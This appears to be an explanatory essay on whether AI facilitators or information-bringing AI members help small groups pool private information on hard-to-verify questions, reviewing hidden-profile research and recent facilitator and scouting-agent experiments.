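# Whether AI Participation in Group Deliberation Improves Accuracy on Hard-to-Verify Questions

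## How groups pool private information, and why they often fail

Group deliberation means discussing a question before deciding it. Juries, medical boards and hiring committees work this way, partly because their members know different facts and can combine them through discussion. Researchers have recently begun to add AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to such discussions. It is still unclear whether this makes the groups' answers more accurate, and it is hardest to tell when a group cannot check its answer.

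Proposals differ over what the AI should do. An AI facilitator guides the discussion, for instance by asking a quiet member what she knows, but has no facts about the options. An AI member contributes facts or judgments of its own. Other researchers would keep the AI out of the conversation, have people make their judgments separately, and combine those judgments by a vote or an average. Evaluating these proposals requires understanding a weakness that psychologists have studied in human groups since the 1980s. Members often fail to share information that only they have, and when they do share it, the others give it too little weight.

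### Questions the judges cannot check

A hard-to-verify question is one whose answer the people judging it cannot check when they must decide. Quite different situations fit that description.

Sometimes someone other than the judges has the answer. For example, a psychologist who writes a puzzle for an experiment has the answer key she will use to score the participants. Sometimes nobody has the answer yet but later events will reveal it, as with a forecast of whether a company will default within the year. Other questions, such as how a city should divide its budget between policing and parks, have no agreed answer because informed people disagree about what would make an answer right.

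A researcher can score the accuracy of answers to the puzzle today and to the forecast next year. The city budget has no correct answer to score against, so she must measure something else, such as whether the participants found the discussion fair. The experiments described below all use puzzles for which the experimenters, but not the participants, knew the best option.

Hard-to-verify questions have become a practical problem in training AI models. Developers adjust a model based on which of its outputs human raters prefer. If the raters cannot tell good outputs from bad, the training will reward the wrong behaviour. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes this problem. AISI assumes that each output has a quality one could in theory know, even if nobody can discern it immediately,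 and that the model has more knowledge of the task than its judges do. Its example is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run.

AISI then asks whether such judges would rate outputs better if they discussed their preferences first, and whether it would help to pool several people's ratings, giving more weight to the confident ones. It also asks how raters should use weaker AI systems as assistants, since people may ignore the help out of overconfidence or follow it uncritically. AISI poses these as open problems for researchers and does not yet offer answers.

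Discussion can help only if several raters know more together than each knows alone, and often they do. Two people who review the same long program will have read different parts of it closely, and one may know of a fault in a component that the other has never used. But groups often fail to use knowledge that only some of their members have.

### The hidden profile

Psychologists study this with a task in which they control exactly who knows what. Facts that every member has before the discussion are common information. Facts that only one member has are private information. (Many papers say "shared" and "unshared" instead.)

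Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and that every merit counts equally. All three know the same four merits of option B. Option A has six merits, but each person knows only two of them, and each knows a different two.

| | Merits of A | Merits of B | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 (private) | 4 (common) | B |
| Member 2 | 2 (private) | 4 (common) | B |
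| Member 3 | 2 (private) | 4 (common) | B |
| All facts pooled | 6 | 4 | A |

A group of three can hold information that favors option A overall, even though each member's share favors option B. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this arrangement in 1985, and Stasser later named it the hidden profile. If the members voted before discussing what they knew, all three would reasonably choose B. Averaging their judgments can fail in the same way, and *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows this with an example of three people judging a suspect's guilt.

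*Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) explains why it is useful to study hidden profiles, in which every member's own facts point away from the option that the pooled facts support. Discussion takes time and money, so it has to improve the decision enough to justify them. When each member's own facts already point to the same option as the pooled facts (a manifest profile), a simple vote gives the right answer. Members may learn something by talking, but they cannot improve the decision. The paper therefore treats a hidden profile as necessary for a group to outdo both its individual members and a vote among them. That is a little too strong, since a group in which only two of three members have misleading facts could also gain from talking. Still, the hidden profile is the clearest case in which discussion should help.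 Experimenters create hidden profiles on purpose, so their experiments don't show how often real committees face them.

Groups are bad at pooling private information. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) recounts the 1985 experiment, in which 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but 18% did when the same facts were split into a hidden profile. Across later studies, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups without special help had success rates mostly between 0% and 30%. Those studies covered business, personnel, medical and criminal cases, and some participants were senior practitioners.

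The largest summary is a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which statistically combined 65 hidden-profile studies from some 25 years of research. It compared groups that faced a hidden profile with groups whose members all had the full information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that the hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision. This is a ratio, so it does not show how often groups succeed on any given task. Larger groups talked longer and covered a larger share of the common information, but they did not reliably bring out more of the private information or make better decisions. Groups of AI models show the same failure when each model holds only some of the facts.

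In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested whether groups fail because participants don't care or because they value the facts differently from the experimenters. They attached a rating to each characteristic of the candidates and paid people for choosing the best one. Preferences became much more uniform, but the groups still found the best candidate, A, less often than they would have by guessing. A guess has some chance of picking A, whereas the misleading facts that members held led groups to B.

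### Why common facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus offered an explanation that assumes no prejudice on anyone's part. Suppose each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. A fact with n holders stays out of the discussion only if all n of them keep silent, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that somebody mentions it is therefore

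1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member of a three-person group independently has a probability p = 0.3 of mentioning any fact they know, a private fact, known to only one member, has a 0.30 chance of coming up. A common fact, known to all three, has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Common facts come up more than twice as often merely because more people can mention them.

In the example, the discussion will bring out on average about 2.6 of B's four merits and only 1.8 of A's six. What each member knows afterwards matters more. She began with two of A's merits and can expect to hear 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 of the four that the other members hold. After an entirely honest conversation, she knows about 3.2 merits of A and still prefers B, because she already knew all four of B's. The two counts would be equal only at p = 0.5, when each private fact has an even chance of coming up.

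The formula also suggests why making a group larger doesn't solve the problem. In a group of eight, with p still at 0.3, the chance for a common fact rises to 0.94, while the chance for a private fact stays at 0.30. In practice, p may well fall as the group grows, since each person gets less time to speak, and this would reduce the chance for a private fact further. The pattern agrees with Lu, Yuan and McLeod's findings on larger groups.

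Real discussions follow the model only roughly. In the 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues videotaped three-person groups and counted which facts came up. The groups facing a hidden profile mentioned 79% of the common facts and 55% of the private ones. The gap is in the expected direction but smaller than the formula implies. If p were 0.55, common facts should have come up about 91% of the time. Participants knew that each of them held some unique information and had no strict time limit, both of which may have helped them share it. Groups also differed a good deal from one another, so averages across them test the formula only loosely.

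A later version of the model, by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), accounts for the passage of time. As the group runs out of common facts to state, each new contribution is increasingly likely to be a private one. Discussion should therefore correct some of the imbalance, but only if it lasts long enough.

### Three ways a discussion goes wrong

Sampling only partly explains why groups fail to solve hidden profiles. Brodbeck and colleagues' information asymmetries model combines three causes of this failure.

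One reason groups fail to pool information is that they negotiate over the preferences their members brought with them and never properly exchange facts. Someone asks who favours what, a majority appears, and the rest go along with it. Brodbeck and colleagues point to a study of juries in which about a third took votes early and often, another third reviewed the evidence before turning to a verdict, and the remainder had no clear style. They also cite an experiment by Gigone and Hastie in which groups made an average of 36 similar decisions in 56 minutes, mostly by trading opinions. In an extreme case taped by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, three members who all preferred the same candidate told one another so and chose him without mentioning a single fact about any candidate. This habit is harmless and saves time with a manifest profile, but with a hidden profile the starting preferences are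 wrong, so a group that quickly agrees on them makes the wrong choice.

Groups that do exchange facts tend to dwell on common information. They state more of it, as the formula predicts, and they also repeat it more. In the taped discussions, each common fact, once stated, came up again 2.22 times on average, against 1.78 for a private one. People also tend to favour facts that support what they already prefer. Brodbeck and colleagues suggest that they may want to look consistent, feel that conversation obliges them to argue for their own choice, or sincerely think the supporting facts are better. In a hidden profile, the crucial facts are private and also count against nearly everyone's initial preference, so both tendencies reduce the attention they get.

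The remaining failure occurs after a member has shared a fact that only she knew. People put more trust in facts that others confirm, and since nobody else can vouch for hers, it counts for less than a fact the whole group already had. Psychologists call this social validation. Brodbeck and colleagues discuss it alongside two other tendencies: people rate information they already held above information they hear from others, and they find flaws more readily in facts that contradict their preference. They report an experiment in which participants placed more value on facts that other members could corroborate, whether or not the participants had held those facts beforehand.

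Pooling private information takes two steps. Members must first state their private facts in the discussion (surfacing), and the group must then give those facts due weight in its decision (integration). Early negotiation and dwelling on common information hinder surfacing, while distrust of unconfirmed facts hinders integration even when every fact has been stated. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) isolated the integration problem by testing individuals instead of groups. In their first experiment, participants received misleading individual information about a personnel decision and then read the record of a discussion in which the members exchanged everything they knew. Most still missed the right candidate. The second experiment traced the error to participants judging new facts by how well they fit an existing preference.

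These failures also reinforce one another. Early agreement ends a discussion before its later part, when private facts would be more likely to surface. People do not bother to mention facts they consider unimportant. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, later reduced the problem to two quantities, intensity and bias, that a group has to get right both when it discusses information and when its members process it.

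The model predates AI group members, but researchers now apply it to them. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment built around the model. The paper's reasoning about social validation implies that an AI member is most useful when it has a fact that no one else has, which means no human member can confirm it.

Brodbeck and colleagues cite experiments in which human groups discussed more private information, and solved hidden profiles more often, when members knew one another's areas of expertise. Members then have a reason to speak up on their own subjects and to believe others on theirs. The benefit is limited because experts also talk about subjects outside their expertise, and when they do, they tend to bring up what everyone already knows.

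### Disagreement as a partial remedy

Disagreement helps too, according to an unusually careful experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. They had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates, A to D, each with ten attributes. Candidate C was clearly the best on the full information, with seven advantages and three drawbacks, while each of the others had four advantages and six drawbacks. In the groups that faced a hidden profile, each participant saw only six attributes per candidate, with three advantages and three drawbacks for C and four advantages and two drawbacks for each rival. In pretests, 87% of people with the full information chose C, compared with 11% of those with partial information.

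Participants memorised their facts, stated a preference and handed in their notes. The experimenters then used those preferences to form some groups whose members agreed from the start and others whose members did not. This let them separate whether the members disagreed from whether any of them was right, which earlier studies had mixed up.

| Group at the start | Groups that chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
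| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| Hidden profile, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Hidden profile, members disagreed and all were wrong | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Hidden profile, members disagreed and one preferred C | 26 of 42 | 62% |

About a quarter of the groups whose members disagreed and were all wrong still reached C through discussion. This is striking because nobody in those groups had initially wanted C, so no vote could have produced it. The success rate did not differ between groups with one dissenter and groups whose three members all wanted different candidates.

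The tapes suggest how disagreement helped. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups without it, and brought up 71% of the available facts against 54%. While arguing over the candidates they liked, they also said more about C, the one they did not like, and the amount of talk about C statistically accounted for the gain. In this analysis, the length of the discussion mattered more than how balanced it was. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that only length matters, because other experiments had produced more discussion without better decisions.

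The benefit from disagreement among members who were all wrong was modest and only just statistically significant (p = .044). The higher rate for groups with a supporter of C also calls for caution, because the experimenters could not randomly assign who would favour C on partial facts, and those who did may have weighed the attributes differently from the rest. Stasser and Titus looked for a benefit from disagreement in 1985 and found none. When they gave members conflicting information, 12% of groups succeeded, against 24% when everyone's information favoured the same option. But they had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and by a later count at most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the preferences they intended.

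It is less clear whether disagreement helps when someone is assigned to provide it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which assigning a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the group, improved group decisions. But for hidden profiles, Brodbeck and colleagues report that simulated dissent did not correct groups' handling of information enough to improve their choices. This finding may also apply to an AI assigned to dissent, since its dissent would be simulated too.

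The 62% is also puzzling because research on group problem solving, much of it by Patrick Laughlin, suggests that a lone member with the right answer needs either a way to demonstrate that it is right or at least one ally to win over the others. The lone supporters of C started with neither, since each held only her own share of the facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues conclude that the proof emerged during the discussion, once the group had shared enough facts to see that C had the better record. The experiment made this fairly easy, because the attributes were of similar weight, so that counting them would nearly settle the matter, and the instructions told every group that one candidate was clearly the best. People who rate an AI's output or forecast a default get no such assurance, and they may pool everything they know and still be unable to show one another who is right.

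## The case for an AI facilitator that does not know the answer

A group facing a hidden profile already has all the facts it needs, but often fails to share or weigh them properly. An AI could help without any information about the options. It can detect from the conversation alone whether a member has been silent for ten messages, whether the group keeps going back to the same two facts, and whether everyone agreed within a minute without discussing an alternative. An AI facilitator responds to these signs and leaves people to weigh the facts and choose.

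This proposal is especially attractive for hard-to-verify questions. If an AI recommends an answer, members cannot check it any better than they could check their own opinions. Most of what a facilitator writes is easier to check. If it lists the facts mentioned so far, members can scroll up and compare, and if it remarks that someone has been quiet, they can see whether that is true. A group could therefore benefit from an AI facilitator even if its members could not judge the AI's own answer.

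The argument assumes that the group's members hold the necessary facts between them and that a better discussion leads to a better decision. The second assumption may not hold. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft experiment, found no reliable rise in accuracy with an AI facilitator. The best evidence in favour comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a large rise.

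### How the facilitator works

Córdova and colleagues built their facilitator on OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and connected it to a text chat. The system checks the chat every ten seconds. When it finds a new message, it sends GPT-5 the transcript and a prompt to rate, from 0 to 100, how helpful each of three interventions would be at that moment: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message that argues against the group's current favourite. The prompt describes 60 to 70 as moderate need and 80 to 100 as strong need, and the system acts only if the highest score is above 70.

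GPT-5 then writes a message for the highest-scoring intervention, in fewer than 75 words. Before posting it, the system checks the chat again. If someone has spoken in the meantime, it discards the message and rescores the updated conversation. Participants in earlier brainstorming research had found badly timed AI messages disruptive. To avoid pestering people, GPT-5 is also prompted to lower the score of any intervention it has used recently, and of all three when the discussion has just begun.

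| Intervention | What raises its score | What GPT-5 writes | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Members discuss several things at once, repeat points or ask what they have covered | The attributes mentioned so far for each candidate, sorted by rating | Too many facts to keep track of |
| Nudge | One or two people dominate, or a member is silent or offers only general impressions | A friendly request to that member to discuss particular attributes | Quiet members keep their private facts to themselves |
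| Devil's advocate | Everyone agrees quickly and nobody objects | The current favourite, a rival, and reasons to prefer the rival | The group settles on a choice too early |

The nudge helps bring out facts, especially private ones. In Stasser and Titus's model, with p again at 0.3, giving a member a second, equally good opportunity to speak raises the chance that her private fact comes up from 0.30 to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The chance for a common fact rises less, from about 0.66 to 0.76, because the other two members could have mentioned it anyway.

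The summary should help more with integration, because it lists each fact once, however often the group has repeated it, and puts facts that only one person could vouch for next to facts that everyone already knew. The devil's advocate message, if it works, keeps the group from ending the discussion as soon as it first agrees.

The AI facilitator, GPT-5, was not given any candidate's ratings, but its prompt listed which attributes each member alone could see, so it could ask the right person about teaching or research funding. Someone running a real meeting would rarely have such a list. The summaries also counted each candidate's "exceptional" ratings, and under the rules of the task the candidate with the most was the right choice. Once members had stated the facts, they had little left to work out.

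Córdova and colleagues suggest that a facilitator without access to the ratings could suit groups that do not want to share sensitive information with an AI. That seems doubtful, since the facilitator reads the chat, including any private facts it succeeds in drawing out.

### What the experiment found

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, and put them in 138 groups of three. Each group chose one of three candidates for a faculty post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications and mentorship. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two that the others did not see.

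Candidate A was the right choice, with four exceptional ratings against three each for B and C, but no member could see this alone. One member's sheet showed three exceptional ratings for A, another's three for B, and the third's three for C. On each sheet, one of the other two candidates had two exceptional ratings and the other had one. Members knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was correct and that others might hold different information. They made an initial choice, chatted for at least five minutes with their sheets still in view, and then voted separately. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

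The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to each of three conditions: no AI, a separate AI facilitator for each member whose messages only that member could see, or one shared AI facilitator that posted to everyone. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A.

| | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct groups | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
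| Private facts about A stated, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of common facts, compared with no AI | – | 52% less | 38% less (not significant) |
| Messages agreeing on a choice, compared with no AI | – | 57% more | 59% more |

The improvement in correct decisions was statistically significant for each AI condition (p = 0.022). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either kind of AI (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), but the size of the improvement remains uncertain because each condition had only 46 groups.

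The evidence that the AI improved the exchange of facts is weaker. Only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private facts about A that groups brought up, and even those groups brought up fewer than half of them. The private facilitators roughly halved the repetition of common facts when the researchers adjusted for how many messages a group sent and how many different attributes it discussed, but the raw counts did not differ significantly. Córdova and colleagues present these changes as only a possible explanation for the higher accuracy.

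It is also unclear which of the three interventions mattered, because GPT-5 could use any of them in every facilitated group. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one, and nudges reached 22% and 59%. Summaries seem most likely to have mattered, since nearly every participant with an AI saw at least one and the summaries applied the decision rule. If so, a shared page where members ticked off exceptional ratings might have worked as well, but no group in the experiment had one.

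The task was also easier than the hardest hidden profiles, because one member's facts favoured A from the beginning. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that it would be harder if everyone leaned toward the same wrong candidate. In the pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 62% of the groups that began with one supporter of the right candidate succeeded without a facilitator, but they had far more time to talk than the groups here, whose median chat lasted 7.7 minutes. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but an AI facilitator may mostly make up for the shortcomings of a brief chat between strangers.

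The researchers also excluded 48 groups under preregistered rules, mostly because someone failed to vote. Four of the 48 had a member who never sent a message. Such members are the people a nudge should reach, so the results do not show whether the AI can bring in someone who says nothing.

### Private or public messages

A facilitator that addresses people privately can encourage a quiet member without embarrassing her. There was some reason to expect this to work better than public encouragement. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) compared five ways for a chat agent to encourage people who contribute little, and Córdova and colleagues cite their work as showing that private nudges are more effective.

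In the hiring task, the same number of groups answered correctly with a shared facilitator as with private ones, but participants preferred the shared one. They rated it higher on all eight questions about their experience, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some people with private facilitators complained that everyone was getting different messages. Participants in all three conditions rated the workload and their group's discussion about equally, so the preference seems to be about the AI itself. These results favor the shared facilitator as the default.

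The groups may have reached their equal totals in different ways. For each member, Córdova and colleagues checked whether A had the most exceptional ratings among the facts on her own sheet and those stated in the chat. If it did, she had sufficient reason to choose A. The next table combines their results into two rows.

| Members with sufficient reason to choose A | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
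|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups correct | 15 of 33 | 10 of 23 |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 groups correct | 11 of 13 | 16 of 23 |

In 23 groups with the shared facilitator, at least two members could see that A was best, compared with 18 groups without AI, as the case for facilitation predicts. With private facilitators, only 13 groups got that far, yet 26 chose A. Nine of the eleven additional correct groups in that condition come from the row in which at most one member had sufficient reason to choose A.

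Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may help people act correctly on limited knowledge, for instance by repeating a fact that a member had discounted because it went against her first preference. That could explain the higher success rate where two or three members had good reason to choose A, but it fits less well where the others had not heard enough to prefer A. In many of those groups, the member whose own sheet favoured A may have persuaded the others, or they may have gone along with her to reach agreement. The table may also understate what people knew, because it leaves out vague statements such as "A has many exceptional ratings". Each category contains few cases, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

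### Better judgment or more agreement

Requiring all three members to vote for A makes the result harder to interpret. A group where two members chose A and one held out for B counts as a failure, just like a group where nobody chose A. An AI could therefore raise the score just by persuading holdouts to join a majority that was already right.

The AI made unanimity more likely. The odds that all three members voted for the same candidate, right or wrong, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators and 4.75 times as high with a shared one as without AI. Both ratios exceed the 2.69 for correct decisions. Córdova and colleagues do not publish the number of unanimous groups, but readers can work it out, because only one set of whole numbers out of 46 fits the reported odds ratios and their confidence intervals.

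| | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups (inferred) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous and correct | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were correct | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| Groups that remained split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

When a group agreed, it was right about as often without the AI as with it. Without AI, 15 of the 23 unanimous groups were correct. At that rate, about 24 unanimous groups with private facilitators and 25 with a shared one would have been correct. The actual number was 26 in each condition. Greater agreement alone could therefore account for about nine or ten of the eleven additional correct groups in each condition.

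The improvement is still useful to groups that must reach a joint decision, because the facilitated groups mostly agreed on the right candidate. There were 14 or 15 more unanimous groups than without AI, and 11 more correct ones. If the AI had pushed split groups to agree on a candidate at random, only about a third of the additional unanimous groups would have been right.

But how much the AI improved people's judgment depends on how members of the split groups voted, which the paper does not report. If A had two of the three votes in 65% of the split groups in every condition, majority rule would have made about 30 groups correct without AI, 32 with private facilitators and 31 with a shared one, so there would have been almost no improvement. If A had a majority in none of them, the difference would remain 15 correct groups against 26. The share of individual participants who voted for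 A would help settle this, and the researchers must have it, since everyone voted separately.

The bonus makes the problem worse, because it paid nothing for a correct vote unless the other two members voted the same way. A member who privately doubted the group's choice therefore had good reason to give in. The same was true without AI, so the bonus alone cannot explain the difference between conditions. But it may have made people more responsive to whatever in the AI's messages encouraged agreement.

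For hard-to-verify questions, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) uses consensus as its main outcome in a task where groups divide money between charities. This is sensible because no division is the correct one. When there is a correct answer that nobody can see, a group that agrees will look successful even if it is wrong. By the counts above, the number of groups that were unanimous and wrong rose from 8 to 11 or 12 with the AI, and those groups could not have told from their votes that they were wrong.

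Pressing for consensus can make a group less accurate, at least when its members are AI models. In an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of three AI judges followed a debate and then had to agree on an answer. Their accuracy fell from 49% before discussion to 44% afterwards, and panels that voted without discussion were more accurate. People may respond differently, and the hiring groups apparently benefited from discussion.

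### What AI devil's advocates add

The hiring experiment did not isolate the effect of its devil's advocate messages, which are meant to prevent hasty agreement. Research on human groups gives reason to doubt that they work, since simulated dissent has not reliably corrected decisions in hidden-profile tasks. Other experiments have tested AI dissent more directly.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-5. They had 120 groups, mostly of three people, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Such predictions are hard to verify, but the researchers could score them because they knew what the defendants had gone on to do. Each participant made a prediction, saw one from a separate AI model and discussed the case with the group, which then decided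 by majority vote. The predictive model was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with few prior offences, whom the researchers had left out of its training data.

Some groups discussed the cases alone. The others each had one of four devil's advocates, which differed in whether they opposed the group's initial majority or the AI's prediction, and in whether they spoke only at the start or replied throughout. Only the one that opposed the AI's prediction and kept replying raised accuracy significantly. The effect was small, and p = 0.047 is weak evidence when there were four comparisons. The improvement came mainly from the kinds of cases the predictive model had been trained on, so this devil's advocate helped little where the model was least accurate.

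The two devil's advocates that opposed the human majority, which were the closest to the version used by Córdova and colleagues, had no significant effect on accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because every member saw the same eight facts about a defendant, so no one had private information to share. A devil's advocate that makes people look for further facts might have more effect in a hidden profile. The devil's advocate here had no further facts to offer, and some participants ignored or mocked it when it repeated itself or asked about details missing from the defendant's file.

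Chiang and colleagues also found that members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest and valued their teammates' information less than people in groups without a devil's advocate did. The researchers suggest that constant argument improved the decisions but made the discussion uncomfortable. Groups that cannot check their answers may judge a facilitator by how the discussion felt, which here would have led them to reject the only version that helped.

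AI dissent may work best against other AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from several AIs relied on it too much when the AIs agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. This fits the only success in the reoffending experiment, where the devil's advocate challenged an AI's prediction. Neither result shows that an AI can persuade a human majority to correct a mistake.

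Disagreeing is even harder when the majority has power over the person who disagrees. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and told the juniors that the seniors would influence their pay. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Every group worked once without AI and once with one of two AI systems. One system wrote its own counterarguments after every eight messages. The other also did this, and let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinions.

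The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. About 80% of the decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI made its own counterarguments. When it relayed their messages, their average rating of how safe they felt speaking up was 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without any AI. Some had expected the AI to give their views more weight, but then saw the seniors dismiss those views. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

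The relay stated the junior's view in the discussion without showing that it came from a person. If groups distrust a fact that only one member can confirm, they may trust one from an AI that cites no source even less. If an AI facilitator detects that someone has something to add, it should probably ask her to say it rather than say it for her. However, the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study did not know that any of the messages came from a colleague, and they might have listened more closely if they had.

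## The case for an AI member that brings information of its own

A facilitator can work only with what the group already knows. In Stasser and Titus's formula, better facilitation raises p, the chance that any given person who knows a fact will mention it. But if nobody knows the fact, it cannot come up, however high p is.

Suppose a committee has to forecast whether a company will default within the year, and the company announced this morning that it had lost its largest customer. If no member has read the announcement, they can pool everything they know and still lack the most important fact. An AI member that searches the news could supply it. The AI might also know from its training how often companies with similar debts have defaulted.

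An AI member could also help with facts that only one person in the group knows. If the AI knows such a fact too, it can mention it when that person doesn't and confirm it when they do. Groups give less weight to facts that nobody else can confirm, so confirming the fact may help as much as mentioning it.

People cannot check an AI's answer to a hard-to-verify question, but they can often check a fact it offers. For example, nobody can confirm today that a company will default, but anyone can read an announcement the AI cites. The case is therefore strongest for an AI that contributes facts with their sources and leaves the forecast to people. Its choice of facts would still influence the outcome, and this power to persuade is one reason other researchers would keep AI out of the discussion.

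### How a scouting agent works

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI member of this kind, named Scout, in text chats where small groups predicted baseball games. Scout contributes without being asked and also answers questions.

The software runs when there is new chat activity. A language model then rates the recent conversation on how urgently the group needs information and whether finding it would take research. A specific doubt, or a question put directly to Scout, gets a high rating. Facts that would only deepen the discussion get a lower rating and can wait.

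Scout uses a timing rule to weigh this urgency against how much conversation has passed since it last posted. It can therefore answer a question at once, but it holds back less urgent contributions and may collect more material in the meantime. To find facts, Scout searches the web based on the recent conversation, looking for several short items from different angles, and stores them. When the timing rule allows, it writes a brief conversational message from the stored items and names the source.

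In the trial, Scout posted 0.59 messages a minute, or two or three in a four-and-a-half-minute discussion. The average person posted slightly more, at 0.66 a minute. People wrote just as much with Scout as without it, so its messages added to the human conversation.

In one discussion, a group doubted the San Francisco Giants' pitching and leaned towards the Boston Red Sox. Scout looked up the Giants' starting pitcher and posted that he had done well in recent games. The group then favoured Boston only slightly, predicting that it would win by one or two runs, and it won by two. Scout's information supported the losing team, but it apparently improved the forecast by making the group less confident.

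### What the baseball trial found

On each of five days, Schumann and colleagues recruited 24 to 32 self-described baseball fans and randomly divided them into groups of four or five. Over the five days, the groups discussed 34 games, each due to start that evening. Half the questions were about which team would win and whether the margin would be at least three runs. The other half were about whether the teams' combined runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, and by how much.

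For each question, half the groups had Scout, and the other half had it for the next question. Every group therefore made forecasts both with and without Scout, and every game had forecasts of both kinds. This helps separate Scout's effect from differences in how predictable the games were and how much the groups knew.

The chat platform, Thinkscape, used each participant's messages, rather than a vote, to estimate how strongly they supported each answer. It then combined the estimates into a group forecast between −2 and +2. The researchers placed the actual result on the same scale and measured its distance from the forecast. They also counted how often the group picked the right side.

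| | With Scout | Without Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: correct picks | 42 of 55 (76.4%) | 33 of 55 (60.0%) |
| Winner: accuracy expected from betting odds | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| Total runs: correct picks | 21 of 51 (41.2%) | 22 of 49 (44.9%) |
| Total runs: accuracy expected from betting odds | 50.6% | 52.8% |

Scout reduced the average error in predicting winners by 25% (p = 0.006). Correct picks rose from 60.0% to 76.4%, a borderline significant change. Schumann and colleagues give p = 0.050, while an ordinary two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.07. Scout had no significant effect on the error in predicting total runs (p = 0.481).

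Scout's effects on questions about winners and questions about total runs did not differ significantly (p = 0.059), so the trial does not establish that Scout helps more with winners. Schumann and colleagues suggest that Scout helps only groups that already know something about the question, since fans are more used to predicting winners than totals. If the difference is real, the wording of the questions could also explain it. The question about total runs included the bookmakers' line, which already reflected much of the information that Scout could find on the web. The question about winners came without odds, so Scout had more to add.

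Scout may have looked up the odds. The researchers gave it unrestricted access to the open web and do not report blocking betting odds or expert predictions, both of which are easy to find on the day of a game. If Scout passed these on, the trial would mainly show that groups do better when someone gives them a good forecast. It would be weaker evidence that they reason better with more facts.

The table gives some indirect evidence against this. The expected accuracy appears to be the average chance of winning, according to the odds, of the teams the groups chose. If Scout had persuaded groups to follow the bookmakers, this figure should have risen noticeably, but it was 56.2% with Scout and 55.1% without.

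However, this also makes the main result harder to believe. Groups with Scout chose teams that were barely better according to the bookmakers' odds than those chosen by groups without it, yet their choices won 16 percentage points more often. Either Scout helped them notice things the bookmakers had missed, or they were lucky. Schumann and colleagues stress that groups with Scout beat the odds by a significant margin (p = 0.002). But the 58 forecasts about winners in each condition covered only about 17 games, with three or four groups forecasting each one. If Scout found the same fact for several groups and the game happened to go that way, that one result produced several successes. The analysis of errors adjusts for some games being harder to predict than others, but not for Scout being helpful on some games and misleading on others.

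Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes both Scout and Thinkscape. The company's software also inferred the forecasts from the chat, so the results depend on how accurately it inferred people's opinions. An independent trial with more games, in which participants state their own forecasts, would be much more convincing.

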